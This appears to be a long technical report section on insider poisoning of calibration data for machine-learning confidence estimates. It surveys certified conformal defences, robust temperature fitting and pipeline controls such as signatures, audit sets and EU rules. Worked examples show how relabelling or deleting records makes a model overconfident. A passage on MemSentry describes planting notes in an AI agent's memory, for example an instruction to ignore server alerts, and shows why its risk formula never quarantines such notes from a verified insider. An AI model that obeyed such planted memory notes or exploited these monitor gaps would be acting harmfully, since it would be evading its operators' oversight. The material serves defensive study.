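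Cleaning doesn't always cause this harm. The method in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* removes records that tend to raise the error of models trained on random subsets containing them. When it shrank the prediction sets in the test described earlier, coverage stayed above the 90% target. The result probably depends on how many of the removed records had wrong labels and how many were correctly labeled but hard to classify.

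Hao and colleagues use different models for cleaning and for evaluation, which reduces the bias but can't remove it when the models share mistakes. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* instead keeps every record and corrects the measured accuracy in each confidence bin for an estimated rate of label errors. In the toy case, correcting for a known error rate of 2% raises the apparent accuracy of 88.4% to the true 90%. The correction assumes that the errors are random. If an insider had instead relabelled 20 of the model's errors, the apparent accuracy would be 92%, and the correction would raise it to about 94%.

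### Malice or error

Finding the damage doesn't establish that anyone meant to cause it. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* shows that honest label errors can lower coverage too, so overconfidence alone is not evidence of sabotage. If 80 labels are wrong and all of them match the model's answers, chance is not a plausible explanation, but a hurried annotator could have accepted the model's suggestions.

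The company has to make the same repairs whether the cause was an honest mistake or sabotage. It needs to recalibrate on clean, representative records, choose its thresholds again and recheck decisions that relied on the wrong confidence estimates. It can do this before it knows the cause, as long as it keeps a copy of the suspect records for the investigation. Intent does affect how widely the company should look for further damage. After an honest mistake, it can check the records that the same person or script handled in the same way, but after sabotage it has to check everything the saboteur could have changed, including the audit set.

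## Calibration methods that tolerate some poisoned data

Detection can fail, so a company may also want a calibration method that limits the harm a few undetected bad records can do. Researchers have proved such limits for conformal prediction, provided the attacker altered no more than a stated number or share of the records. Such limits are less well established for fitted probabilities, although robust statistics offers some tools.

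### Assuming the worst about k records

The method of Zargarbashi and colleagues needs only the company's calibration file, which may be poisoned, and a budget $k$, the largest number of records an attacker could have altered. It uses the most cautious conformal threshold that any dataset differing from this file in at most $k$ records would give. When high scores mean a poor fit, as in the earlier sections, the most cautious threshold is the highest one.

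If the attacker altered at most $k$ records, then changing them back gives one of the datasets the method considers, so the clean threshold is among the candidates. The chosen threshold is at least as high as the clean one, and raising a threshold cannot lower coverage. Coverage of the true answers is therefore at least the promised 90%.

For altered labels, the necessary increase in the threshold can be found by counting ranks. A classifier with several classes nearly always gives some label a very low probability, so in the worst case, $k$ records with low scores would have had very high ones under their correct labels. With 1,000 records and a miscoverage level of 10%, allowing for this moves the threshold from the 901st smallest score to the $(901+k)$th. The table shows the resulting coverage for $k=50$.

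| What the insider did | Ordinary threshold | Conservative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Lowered the 50 largest scores | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Raised 50 low scores to the top | 95.0% | Up to 100%, with every answer in every set |

If the insider attacks in the expected direction, the method recovers the original threshold exactly. If nobody has tampered with the file, users get larger prediction sets than they need. The last row shows that protecting against overconfidence in this way also makes the opposite attack easier. Ordinarily, an insider has to raise 100 scores to make the sets useless, but an allowance of 50 cuts that number in half.

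The theorem does not cover deleted records, but the same count works for them if the company knows how many records the file should contain. The company can then add an infinitely high score for each missing record. If an insider deletes the 50 largest scores, the ordinary rule takes the 856th smallest of the remaining 950. With 50 infinite scores added, the rule takes the 901st smallest, which is the original threshold.

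Zargarbashi and colleagues treat altered inputs separately, and assume that the attacker moved each one by at most a fixed distance, measured between pixel values for images and by the number of flips for yes-or-no features. Their method averages each record's score over many randomly perturbed copies of the input. This average changes slowly as the input changes, so they can calculate upper and lower limits for the score of the unaltered input. They use the whole distribution of scores over the copies, which gives tighter limits and smaller prediction sets than an earlier method, designed for attacks on deployed inputs, that used only the mean.

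The remaining problem is to find which $k$ records would shift the threshold furthest if moved to their limits. This can be written as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The result can also be combined with protection against altered inputs in deployment. The distance limit suits subtle edits to images better than an insider's rewriting of an injury account from scratch. For such rewriting, the company can use the rank count instead, which allows $k$ scores to take any value.

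### A stricter miscoverage level

The conservative threshold is costly because it allows for the worst choice of records. If the bad records replaced a random share $\delta$ of the file, a much smaller correction is enough. Zhang and colleagues take it from Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani's *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. The company runs the usual procedure at a stricter miscoverage level,

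$$\alpha' = \alpha(1-\delta).$$

With a target miss rate of 10% and 5% of records bad, $\alpha'$ is 9.5%. If new cases came from the same mixture as the contaminated file, 95% genuine and 5% bad, conformal prediction would guarantee coverage of at least 90.5%. The bad cases can contribute at most 5 of those percentage points, so the genuine cases must contribute at least 85.5. Since genuine cases make up 95% of the mixture, their own coverage is at least 85.5/95, or 90%.

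In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved that no weaker correction of this kind works in general. In their example, the model always predicts 0, genuine outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and every bad record has an outcome of exactly 0, which gives it the lowest possible score. As the calibration set grows, coverage of genuine cases approaches $1-\alpha'/(1-\delta)$, or zero if that is negative. This is below target whenever $\alpha'$ is larger than $\alpha(1-\delta)$. With 5% contamination and $\alpha'$ left at 10%, coverage approaches 89.5%. The result concerns the worst case, so a company that knew more about its bad records might need less correction.

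This guarantee does not extend to an insider who picks which records to poison, because the calculation treats the remaining genuine records as a random sample of genuine cases. Zhang and colleagues also allow for an attacker who replaces a fixed number of records, but only if those records are chosen uniformly at random. An insider who lowers the 50 largest scores removes the model's worst cases from the genuine records. The corrected rule then uses the 906th smallest score in the poisoned file, which was originally the 856th. Coverage is 85.5%, so the correction recovers half a percentage point of the five lost to the attack.

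If the attacker chose which 5% of records to poison, the company would have to subtract that share from $\alpha$ instead of scaling by it, giving $\alpha-\delta$, or 5%. The threshold is then the 951st smallest score, the same as under the conservative rule with $k=50$. The two defences differ only in what they assume about how the attacker selects records, and the gap between them is widest for strict targets. With a 1% miscoverage level and 0.5% of records poisoned, the company would use 0.995% if the records were selected at random and 0.5% if the attacker chose them.

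### Dividing the records into groups and voting

Scholten and Günnemann aim to protect the prediction set of each individual case as well as average coverage. Their defence against calibration poisoning has four steps:

1. Compute a hash of each calibration record's input, a whole number that depends only on its content. For images they use the sum of the pixel values.
2. Assign the record to one of $k_c$ groups by the remainder when the hash is divided by $k_c$.
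3. Calibrate a separate conformal threshold on each group.
4. For a new case, build one prediction set per group, and output the classes that appear in enough of them.

The hash makes each record's group independent of the other records. If the method instead assigned records by their position in the file, deleting the first record would shift all the rest and could change every group.

The number of votes a class needs comes from a binomial distribution. If each group's set contains the true class with 90% probability and the votes are independent, then with 22 groups the true class gets 17 votes or fewer 6.2% of the time, and 18 or fewer 17.2% of the time. The method uses the largest count whose cumulative probability is within the 10% miscoverage level. That count is 17, so a class needs at least 18 votes, well above a simple majority.

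An inserted, deleted or relabelled record affects only one group. The certificate covers the worst case, in which one such change can reverse that group's vote on any class. If a class has $m$ votes and the attacker alters $r$ records, the class is certain to stay in the set when $m-r > 17$ and certain to stay out when $m+r \le 17$. A class with all 22 votes is therefore certain to stay in only if at most four records are altered, while a class with no votes is certain to stay out with up to 17 altered.

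#### The CIFAR-10 test

Scholten and Günnemann tested their method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images, 22 groups and 9,000 test images, and averaged the results over five trained models with five calibration samples each. They certified that over 93% of the prediction sets could not lose a class with up to four poisoned records, and that over 87% could not gain a class with up to 15. Coverage on clean data was 90.2%, and the sets contained 0.94 classes on average.

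An average below one means at least 6% of the sets were empty. An empty set contains no classes that could be removed, so it meets the first certificate automatically, but it is useless to anyone who needs an answer.

Each group must also be large enough to support a threshold after the attacker has deleted records from it. The condition for the smallest group is

$$|P_{\min}| - r_c \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1,$$

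where $r_c$ is the number of altered calibration records. At a miscoverage level of 10%, the right-hand side is 9, so a budget of four needs at least 13 records in every group. The test had about 45 per group. At 1% the right-hand side is 99, so 1,000 records support at most ten groups, and the certificate against losing a class then covers a single altered record.

Using more groups allows a larger budget of altered records but leaves fewer records in each group. With 1,000 records, a 10% miscoverage level and groups of equal size, the two conditions limit the guarantee against losing a class to at most eight altered records. The test used a budget of four, half that limit.

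#### Two weaknesses

The coverage proof assumes the votes are independent, but all 22 sets concern the same new case, and a hard case tends to lose many votes at once. If the votes were independent, coverage on clean data should have been at least 93.8%, but Scholten and Günnemann measured 90.2%.

A class gets at least 18 votes exactly when its score is no higher than the fifth-lowest of the 22 thresholds, which is usually lower than a typical threshold. With 49 records per group and the standard threshold rule, clean coverage is therefore about 87%, below the theorem's 90% guarantee. Scholten and Günnemann's formula sets each group's threshold one rank higher, which probably explains why their measured coverage stayed on target.

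The other weakness is that the ordinary threshold, fitted to all 1,000 records, already tolerates four altered records well. They can lower it by at most four ranks, which would remove the true class from about 0.4% of prediction sets. Each record has more influence on a threshold fitted to only 45 records.

The vote can do worse than no defence when the poisoning exceeds its budget. An insider who can compute the hash knows which records share a group, and could lower the ten largest scores in each of five groups. The fifth-lowest threshold would then come from one of those groups, and coverage would fall to about 77%. The same number of edits would reduce the ordinary threshold's coverage only to 85%.

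#### Poisoned training data

Dividing the data makes more sense for training, where a single record can influence the whole model. Scholten and Günnemann split the training data by hash into 100 parts, train a classifier on each, and score a class by how many classifiers choose it. For over 34% of prediction sets, they certified that poisoning up to four training records could not remove a class. The average set grew from 0.94 to 3.18 classes because each classifier learns from much less data.

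They also combined the two defences, using 100 training parts and 40 calibration groups. With up to three poisoned records in each dataset, over 31% of the prediction sets kept their certificate, and the average set had 3.41 classes. This is the relevant setting for a data engineer who can edit both datasets.

Yang, Li and colleagues presented a later method based on the same idea, the *Ensemble Conformal Predictor (EnCP)*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a partition-and-vote defence against bounded poisoning of training or calibration samples. It therefore shares the central condition of Scholten and Günnemann's guarantee, a limit on how many records the attacker can alter.

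### Data held by several parties

When several organisations hold the calibration data, a defence's tolerance can be measured by the number of dishonest participants instead of the number of bad records. Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, consider hospitals that calibrate a shared model without pooling patient records. In computer science, "Byzantine" describes participants who may send anything.

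In the Rob-FCP method, each hospital computes the scores of its own calibration records and sends the server a histogram of those scores. The server measures the distance between every pair of histograms. If it expects $K_b$ honest hospitals, it gives each hospital a maliciousness score, which is the average distance from that hospital's histogram to its $K_b-1$ nearest neighbours. It keeps the $K_b$ hospitals with the lowest maliciousness scores and computes the threshold from their histograms alone. When the number of dishonest hospitals is unknown, the server can estimate it from the histograms.

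A dishonest hospital could avoid exclusion by submitting a histogram close to the honest ones. Kang and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because such a histogram can move the threshold only slightly. The server also has to know how many records each hospital holds, so that a dishonest one can't give itself more weight by claiming a larger sample.

Kang and colleagues' theorem requires honest participants to outnumber dishonest ones, and it bounds, with high probability, how far coverage can stray from the target. Part of the bound shrinks as the honest hospitals collect more records. Another part grows with the differences between honest hospitals and with the amount of data that dishonest ones hold, and it doesn't vanish if all the samples grow together. Their conclusion that coverage approaches the target is therefore most reassuring when the hospitals see similar patients.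 In their experiments on five datasets, coverage and set size were comparable to what the ordinary method achieves when everyone is honest.

Differences between hospitals can also cause the filter to wrongly exclude a hospital. A specialist hospital with unusually difficult cases may have the most distant histogram even if all its records are genuine. Excluding it lowers the threshold and makes the system overconfident about that hospital's patients. Cleaning filters that remove individual records can cause the same problem.

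A single company could use the same procedure on its annotators or suppliers by treating each as a participant. The filter would then depend on most of them being honest and on their cases being similar. It would not help against someone who edits the merged file.

Work on this setting has continued. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* also aims to reduce how much participants have to send. *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers systems that retrieve documents from several parties before answering.

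### Robust fitting of temperature and Platt scaling

The theorems above concern thresholds and prediction sets, and none applies directly to a fitted temperature or Platt curve. Temperature scaling arguably needs protection more, since ten extreme records in the earlier toy set lowered the reported confidence from 90% to 80%.

Robust statistics deals with this by limiting the influence of any one record. Chi and Scott, for example, fit logistic regression by a minimum distance criterion in place of log-loss. A developer who fits a temperature has several ways to limit influence:

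- **Capping:** treat any margin above 8 as 8 during fitting.
- **Squared error:** minimise the squared gap between confidence and outcome instead of the log-loss. An extreme record then has almost no pull on the fit, because a small change in temperature hardly changes its confidence.
- **Trimming:** drop the ten records that fit worst, then refit.

The table applies these methods to the toy set of 1,000 records with margin 4. The figures are calculated from the fitting rules, not taken from published tests. The last row adapts Zargarbashi and colleagues' idea and assumes that 80 of the labels that agree with the model are false.

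| Fitting rule | Clean set | 10 wrong records with margin 40 added | 80 errors relabelled as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 90% | 80% | 98% |
| Log-loss, margins capped at 8 | 90% | 88% | 98% |
| Squared error | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Log-loss, ten worst records trimmed | 91% | 90% | 99% |
| Log-loss, 80 labels assumed false | 82% | 72% | 90% |

Capping and squared error largely prevent the underconfidence attack. Under squared error, no single added record can move the confidence in the toy example by more than about 0.1 percentage points. However, genuine errors with extreme margins also lose their influence. Squared error can also have more than one local minimum, so the simple search that finds the best temperature under log-loss may stop at the wrong value.

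None of the first four rules helps against relabelling, and trimming makes the damage slightly worse by removing half of the errors that the insider left. Once the insider has relabelled 80 errors as correct answers, the file looks just like one from a model that is right 98% of the time, so a robust method has no outliers to discount.

Only the method in the last row counters that attack. Relabelling a correct record as wrong always lowers the fitted confidence, and the larger the record's margin, the larger the drop. The developer therefore relabels the $k$ correct records with the largest margins and refits, which gives the lowest confidence that changing any $k$ or fewer labels could produce. If the insider changed at most $k$ labels, restoring the clean labels is one of those possible changes, so the reported confidence is guaranteed to be no higher than a clean fit would have given.

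This guarantee is weaker than the conformal one, because the clean fit itself may be miscalibrated. It also makes the system underconfident when there is no attack. The toy system reports 82% when it is right 90% of the time, and in a realistic set the correct records with the largest margins would pull the fit much lower unless the developer capped those margins. With Platt scaling, a label change can lower confidence in "yes" while raising it in "no", so no single curve is the most cautious for both answers, and the developer would need a separate worst case at each score.

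The effect of poisoning is easier to bound for histogram binning. If an insider can change at most $k$ labels, the value of a bin with $n$ records moves by at most $k/n$, so the developer can subtract that amount from the stated confidence. With 200 records in the top bin and at most four changed labels, a reported 98% becomes 96%. If the insider had raised the bin from 98% to 100% by relabelling its four errors, the subtraction would bring it back to 98%. The developer has to subtract the full $k/n$ in every bin, since the insider may have changed all $k$ labels in any one of them.

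### How large a budget the guarantees cover

All these guarantees depend on a poisoning budget, and the budgets differ widely. The table gives the largest budget each conformal method can cover with 1,000 records and a 10% miscoverage level.

| Method | What the attacker may do | Largest budget | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative threshold | Change labels on any records | 99 records | Low coverage |
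| Level $\alpha(1-\delta)$ | Replace random records | A known share $\delta$ | Low coverage |
| Vote among 22 groups | Insert, delete or relabel any records | 4 records, or 17 against added classes | Changes to a certified case's set |
| Rob-FCP | Send any histogram | Fewer than half the participants | Low or high coverage, within a bound |

Scholten and Günnemann tested a budget of four records, which is 0.4% of the file. In the earlier example, one of the ten annotators relabelled ten of the model's errors, which exceeds that budget. So do all the earlier attacks on 50 or 80 records. The conservative threshold covers those attacks, but when it is set to tolerate 99 poisoned records, it equals the largest score in the file, and coverage on clean data is 99.9% instead of 90%.

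A better algorithm can't raise that limit much. Suppose the insider can alter 100 of the 1,000 records. Whatever the file looks like, the clean version might have contained 100 arbitrarily large scores, and its 901st smallest score would have been one of them. A company that wants to be certain its threshold is at least as high as the clean one must therefore include every answer in every set. An insider who controls the whole file can alter far more records than the limit allows, and one who can also change the calibration code can switch the defence off. The guarantees also don't cover leaking the calibration set into training, because that leaves the calibration file unchanged.

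The company also has to choose the budget, and it can't work out the right value from the calibration file. If it sets $k=10$ and the insider altered 50 records, the conservative threshold gives 86% coverage instead of the documented 90%. A safer choice is the number of records that one dishonest person could have altered, which depends on who has access. If 20 annotators label 50 records each and nobody else can change the file, a budget of 50 covers any one of them, but coverage is 95% rather than 90% when all are honest. If ten annotators label 100 records each, no finite threshold protects against even one dishonest annotator.

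## Safeguards for the data pipeline

A company can rely on a certified calibration method only if it limits how many records any one person can change. The controls below do this at different points, from the choice of records to the deployed parameters. The estimates of their effect are calculations, not test results, and are based on the earlier toy set of 1,000 records, on which the model is right 90% of the time.

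### Sampling and labelling

The company should draw its calibration cases at random and fix the draw before anyone sees the model's scores on them. Before drawing, it should freeze the list of eligible cases and write down the sample size and the rule for unusable cases. An insider then cannot pick easy cases or quietly drop hard ones, because the list shows which cases belong in the set.

The random seed is a number that determines which records are drawn, so an insider who already had scores and labels for the whole pool could try 1,000 seeds and keep the sample on which the model looked best. The model's apparent accuracy on that sample would be about 93%, although every record was genuine. The company can prevent this by taking the seed from something no employee controls, such as a lottery result published after the list is frozen. Random sampling costs almost nothing, but it doesn't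 catch wrong labels or cases that a data partner withheld before the company made its list.

Two annotators should label each record independently under blind assignment, meaning that software chooses who labels what and neither annotator sees the other's label or the model's answer. If one of them falsely marks a model error as correct, the other will usually disagree, and the record goes to an adjudicator. With ten annotators paired at random, any two share about 22 of the 1,000 records, including about two model errors, so two colluding annotators could get only about two false labels through. Raising the fitted confidence to 95% takes 50 false labels, which would require eight of the ten to collude, compared with five when each record has a single annotator.

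With double labelling, the main insider risk is the adjudicator, who settles disagreements between annotators. If pairs agree only 70% of the time, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' experts did, the adjudicator decides about 300 of 1,000 records, and the model is probably wrong on many of them. Like the annotators, the adjudicator shouldn't see the model's answers. Double labelling also fails if a supervisor's instructions bias every annotator the same way, or if both annotators are AI agents built on the same model. It requires 2,300 judgements instead of 1,000, or about 43 extra hours at two minutes each.

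Different people should label the data, fit the calibration and evaluate the result. The person who fits a temperature can tell from the model's errors which labels to change but can't edit them, while the annotators who can edit labels don't know where the errors are. This arrangement fails if that person and the annotators talk to each other, or if an administrator has access to everything. It also needs at least three people and slows down ordinary work, because an engineer who spots a wrong label has to ask someone else to correct it.

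The same separation should apply to storage. If training jobs can't read the calibration files, the records can leak into training only if someone deliberately copies them.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing even one label produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 code. A company can list every record's hash in a manifest, along with the number of records and the split each belongs to. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and see which records have changed.

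A hash alone doesn't stop an insider who can edit both the records and the manifest, because the insider can simply recompute the codes. A digital signature prevents this by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public one. In the RSA system, the signature $s$ of a manifest with hash $h$ is

$$s = h^{d} \bmod n, \qquad \text{and it is valid if } s^{e} \bmod n = h,$$

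where $d$ is private and $e$ and $n$ are public. With the toy values $n=33$, $e=3$ and $d=7$, a manifest with hash 4 gets the signature 16, because $4^7$ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. To check it, anyone can compute $16^3 \bmod 33$, which is 4. If an insider changes the records so that the hash becomes 5, the old signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires $d$. Real keys use an $n$ with hundreds of digits, and working out $d$ would mean factoring it.

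Hashes and signatures don't help if someone altered the data before signing. If a supervisor relabels 80 errors and the company then signs the file, every later check will correctly confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. Zingg and colleagues describe the same limit for openly published language models. Users can verify hashes and signatures but still have to trust that the training data contains no hidden backdoors.

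Companies should therefore sign data before any cleaning script runs. The labelling tool can sign each label when the annotator submits it, and a contractor can sign each batch on delivery. Scripts need signatures too. Hershkovitz warns that attackers who control preprocessing can insert poisoned samples that survive later validation checks. Computing the hashes takes almost no time. Most of the work is in managing keys, since people leave, lose keys or share them.

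An append-only log records every change after signing. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An insider who controls the log could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless another team keeps a copy of the latest hash. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other US and foreign agencies, recommends a signed, append-only ledger so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". It also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision.

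A log doesn't show whether a change was justified, and it's useless if nobody reads it. It can also conflict with duties to delete data. For example, the European Union's 2026 amendments to its AI Act let providers use sensitive personal data to correct bias, but require them to delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion is easier if the log stores hashes and the reasons for changes, and the records themselves are kept elsewhere.

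### Approving changes

Two-person approval prevents anyone from deleting or relabeling a signed record alone. It stops a lone insider unless the approver agrees to everything, but it doesn't stop two insiders who cooperate. Approvers can also miss the effect of a change that looks reasonable. For example, dropping 100 ambiguous records may sound harmless even if it raises the model's apparent accuracy from 90% to 94.4%.

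A script can calculate this effect and attach it to the request. It should report both the number of records changed and the change in the fitted parameter, because ten extreme records can move a temperature further than 50 ordinary ones. The approver should judge the labels before seeing these figures, to avoid learning the model's answers first. Approving every record would take too long for a large revision, such as the Bureau's translation of old codes into new ones, so the approver can instead check the translation rule and a random sample of its results.

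Companies may be tempted to waive such checks for senior staff whose identity they have verified. Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, published in September, show how badly this can work. Their system protects the long-term memory of AI agents, not calibration data. When someone asks an agent to remember, for instance, that it should ignore alerts from a certain server, MemSentry accepts the note, holds it for human review or quarantines it. It quarantines a note from a verified employee only if its risk score reaches 0.70:

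$$R = 0.25\,(1-T) + 0.30\,s + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,d + 0.10\,r$$

Here $T$ is trust in the sender, $s$ is how dangerous the content looks, $a$ reflects missing permissions, $d$ is the projected damage to security and $r$ is the share of the system affected. All five range from 0 to 1. A verified employee has $T=1$, which makes the first term zero. MemSentry also multiplies the projected damage by $1-T$, so the fourth term is zero. The other three terms add up to at most 0.60, which is too low for the system to quarantine a verified employee's note, whatever it contains.

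In the single-insider experiment, Roy and Basu ran 1,000 scenarios written by GPT-4 as if one verified employee had sent them all. They varied how much of the system the employee had permission to change, from none of it to all of it. MemSentry quarantined none of the 300 attacks at any permission level. Roy and Basu say this is deliberate, because MemSentry is designed to send insiders' dangerous notes to a human reviewer instead.

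MemSentry also became less reliable at holding requests for human review as the employee's permissions grew. Another 300 scenarios were sensitive requests that needed review. When the employee had no permissions, MemSentry held all of them. When the employee had full permissions, it held 91% with the best of four text classifiers and 2.7% with the worst.

A separate test used ten pairs of requests with almost the same wording but different correct decisions. In one pair, an engineer asks to keep a new rating for a server, but only one version includes the owner's approval. None of the four classifiers got more than three pairs right. Two of the 20 requests should have been quarantined, but two classifiers let both through without review.

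An insider who poisons calibration data has a verified identity and permission to edit the records. Identity checks let the company trace who made a change, which helps an investigation, but they are no reason to examine the change less closely. The wording of a request is also weak evidence, since an honest engineer and a saboteur would both write "remove ambiguous records". Approval should depend on how the change affects the fitted confidence, whoever requests it.

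### From signed data to deployed parameters

Before each release, a second person or an automated job should refit the calibration from the signed records and compare the result with the values about to be deployed. This catches an edited temperature, a changed fitting script or records altered after signing. The check is easy because a temperature, unlike a language model's weights, is quick to refit and has a single best value. The company has to store the model's scores with the records, sign the fitting code and keep the software versions fixed. It should also recompute some of the scores with the deployed model, in case someone altered the stored ones.

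Refitting reproduces the bad temperature if the signed data was already poisoned. Attested training, which Zingg and colleagues describe, has the same limitation. A protected part of the processor certifies which program ran on which data. A calibration fit should be small enough to run this way, but the certificate would be just as valid for a poisoned file.

An alert should go off when a fitted parameter moves further than sampling error would explain. NSA and its partners suggest that gradual changes probably reflect data drift and that abrupt ones more likely indicate an attack. An insider who relabels ten more errors at each refresh, as in the earlier example, could therefore make the attack look like drift. If the alert threshold is three times the sampling error and movement is measured from the oldest trusted fit, the alert would go off at about the third refresh. The system would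 then report 93% confidence, still below the 95% release threshold in the earlier review queue. The main drawback is false alarms, because real changes in the cases also move the temperature.

An audit set held by another team can reveal harm from any kind of tampering, including changes made before signing and leaks into training. About 270 cases are enough to detect a five-point drop in coverage, and labelling each case twice and adjudicating disagreements takes about 21 hours. The audit can still miss small gaps and harm to small groups. It also loses value if the calibration team learns which cases it contains, or if the same contractor labels both the audit and calibration sets. The auditors should report only whether the system passed and replace the cases regularly.

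Rollback restores an earlier set of parameters and thresholds, which limits the damage once another control has raised an alarm. In the earlier review queue, each day of delay cost the company \$50,000. The saved temperature has to belong to the model now in use, and it may itself come from poisoned data. Turning calibration off isn't a safe substitute, because the uncalibrated toy model gives the same 98% confidence as the poisoned one. If no trusted version exists, the company has to send the affected cases to reviewers, which takes 333 hours of work a day for 10,000 daily cases. The company can rehearse the switch to check that the old parameters still load and that enough reviewers are available.

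### Which controls catch which operations

| Operation | Controls that work even before signing | Controls that work only after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | Blind double annotation, audit set | Hashes, change log, two-person approval, refit |
| Insert | Fixed random sample, audit set | Hashes, change log, refit |
| Delete | Fixed random sample, audit set | Hashes, change log, two-person approval, refit |
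| Reassign between splits | Fixed random sample, comparison with training data, audit set | Hashes, change log, refit |
| Edit fitted parameters | Not applicable | Refit, parameter alert, audit set |

A parameter alert can also reveal the first four operations if they move the fit far enough and the company has an earlier clean fit to compare it with. The table omits separate roles because they make tampering harder but don't reveal it.

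Comparing the calibration set with the training data can reveal calibration records that someone has copied into the training set. Matching hashes finds exact copies but misses a copy with even one added space. NSA and its partners recommend fuzzy matching and clustering for finding near-duplicates in training data, and the same methods would work for finding altered copies of calibration records.

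### What official texts ask for

The NSA and its partners come closest to covering this problem. They tell organisations to protect data against insider threats from ingestion onward. They also recommend checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run for a full audit if the check fails. Their advice on signatures covers data for training, fine-tuning and "other post-training processes that affect model parameters". That phrase arguably includes fitting a temperature, but it describes setting a conformal threshold less well. They don't mention calibration data in any of their ten recommended practices.

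Two methods suggested for protecting training sets would do harm if a company applied them to calibration data. Removing statistically unusual records leads to the same overconfidence as the cleaning filters described earlier, and adding artificial variations of existing records introduces data that doesn't represent the cases the system will see.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, March 2025 edition) classifies attacks and defences but does not set requirements. It defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples, which leaves out deletion. Its list of what attackers may control has separate entries for training data, the model, test inputs, labels, source code and queries, but none for calibration data. It also excludes attacks that resemble ordinary cybersecurity breaches, which could include an employee's misuse of file access, and leaves them to other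 taxonomies.

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act set rules for high-risk systems, but neither mentions calibration data. The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the version consolidated in July 2026, covers training, validation and testing data. Providers must manage how they collect, label and clean this data, and it must be representative and as free of errors as possible. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* probably bring calibration sets under these rules, because data for fitting "learnable parameters" counts as training data and data for tuning other parameters counts as validation data. However, the Act allows a validation set to be part of the training set, as a fixed or variable split, so it doesn't clearly require providers to keep calibration records out of training.

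The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" and, where appropriate, measures against manipulation of the training data. An insider who edits calibration records is neither unauthorised nor a third party. The article also requires resilience to errors and faults, including those caused by people, which may cover some of the damage an insider does. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but calibration poisoning can leave that figure correct while making the confidence estimates wrong.

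Neither article applies yet. Both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The 2026 amendments postponed application to these dates, partly because technical standards were late. They also let some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. By October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so they could still mention calibration data.

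### A minimum set and a fuller one

No official text prescribes a set of controls for calibration data, so the following recommendations are inferences from the preceding analysis. A team of three or four people could start with these:

- Draw the sample from a frozen list before scoring it, and record the seed.
- Hide the model's answers from the annotator, and have a second person label a random 200 records blind.
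- Hash the labelled file as soon as it is finished, and give the hash to someone outside the team.
- Have a colleague refit the parameters from that file before each release.
- Ask someone who can't edit the calibration set to keep about 60 recent labelled cases and test the system on them.
- Keep the last trusted parameters and practise restoring them.

With sixty audit cases, a team can detect that a system that reports 98% confidence is right only 90% of the time, but it can't reliably detect a five-point drop in coverage. A team that can manage only one of these controls should choose the audit set, because the audit set can detect every operation in the table.

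For high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis or fraud detection, a company should use all the controls in this section. It should have two people label every record, sign each label when it is submitted, and require two people to settle each dispute. If it fits separate thresholds for different groups, it needs a separate audit sample for each group. Reviewers should also check a random share of the cases the system releases automatically.

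These controls also let the certified methods use a less conservative threshold. If software balances the assignments so that no two of the ten annotators share more than 23 records, and nobody can settle a dispute or edit the file alone, a budget of 23 covers any two annotators who collude. The threshold then gives 92.3% coverage when everyone is honest, instead of the intended 90%.
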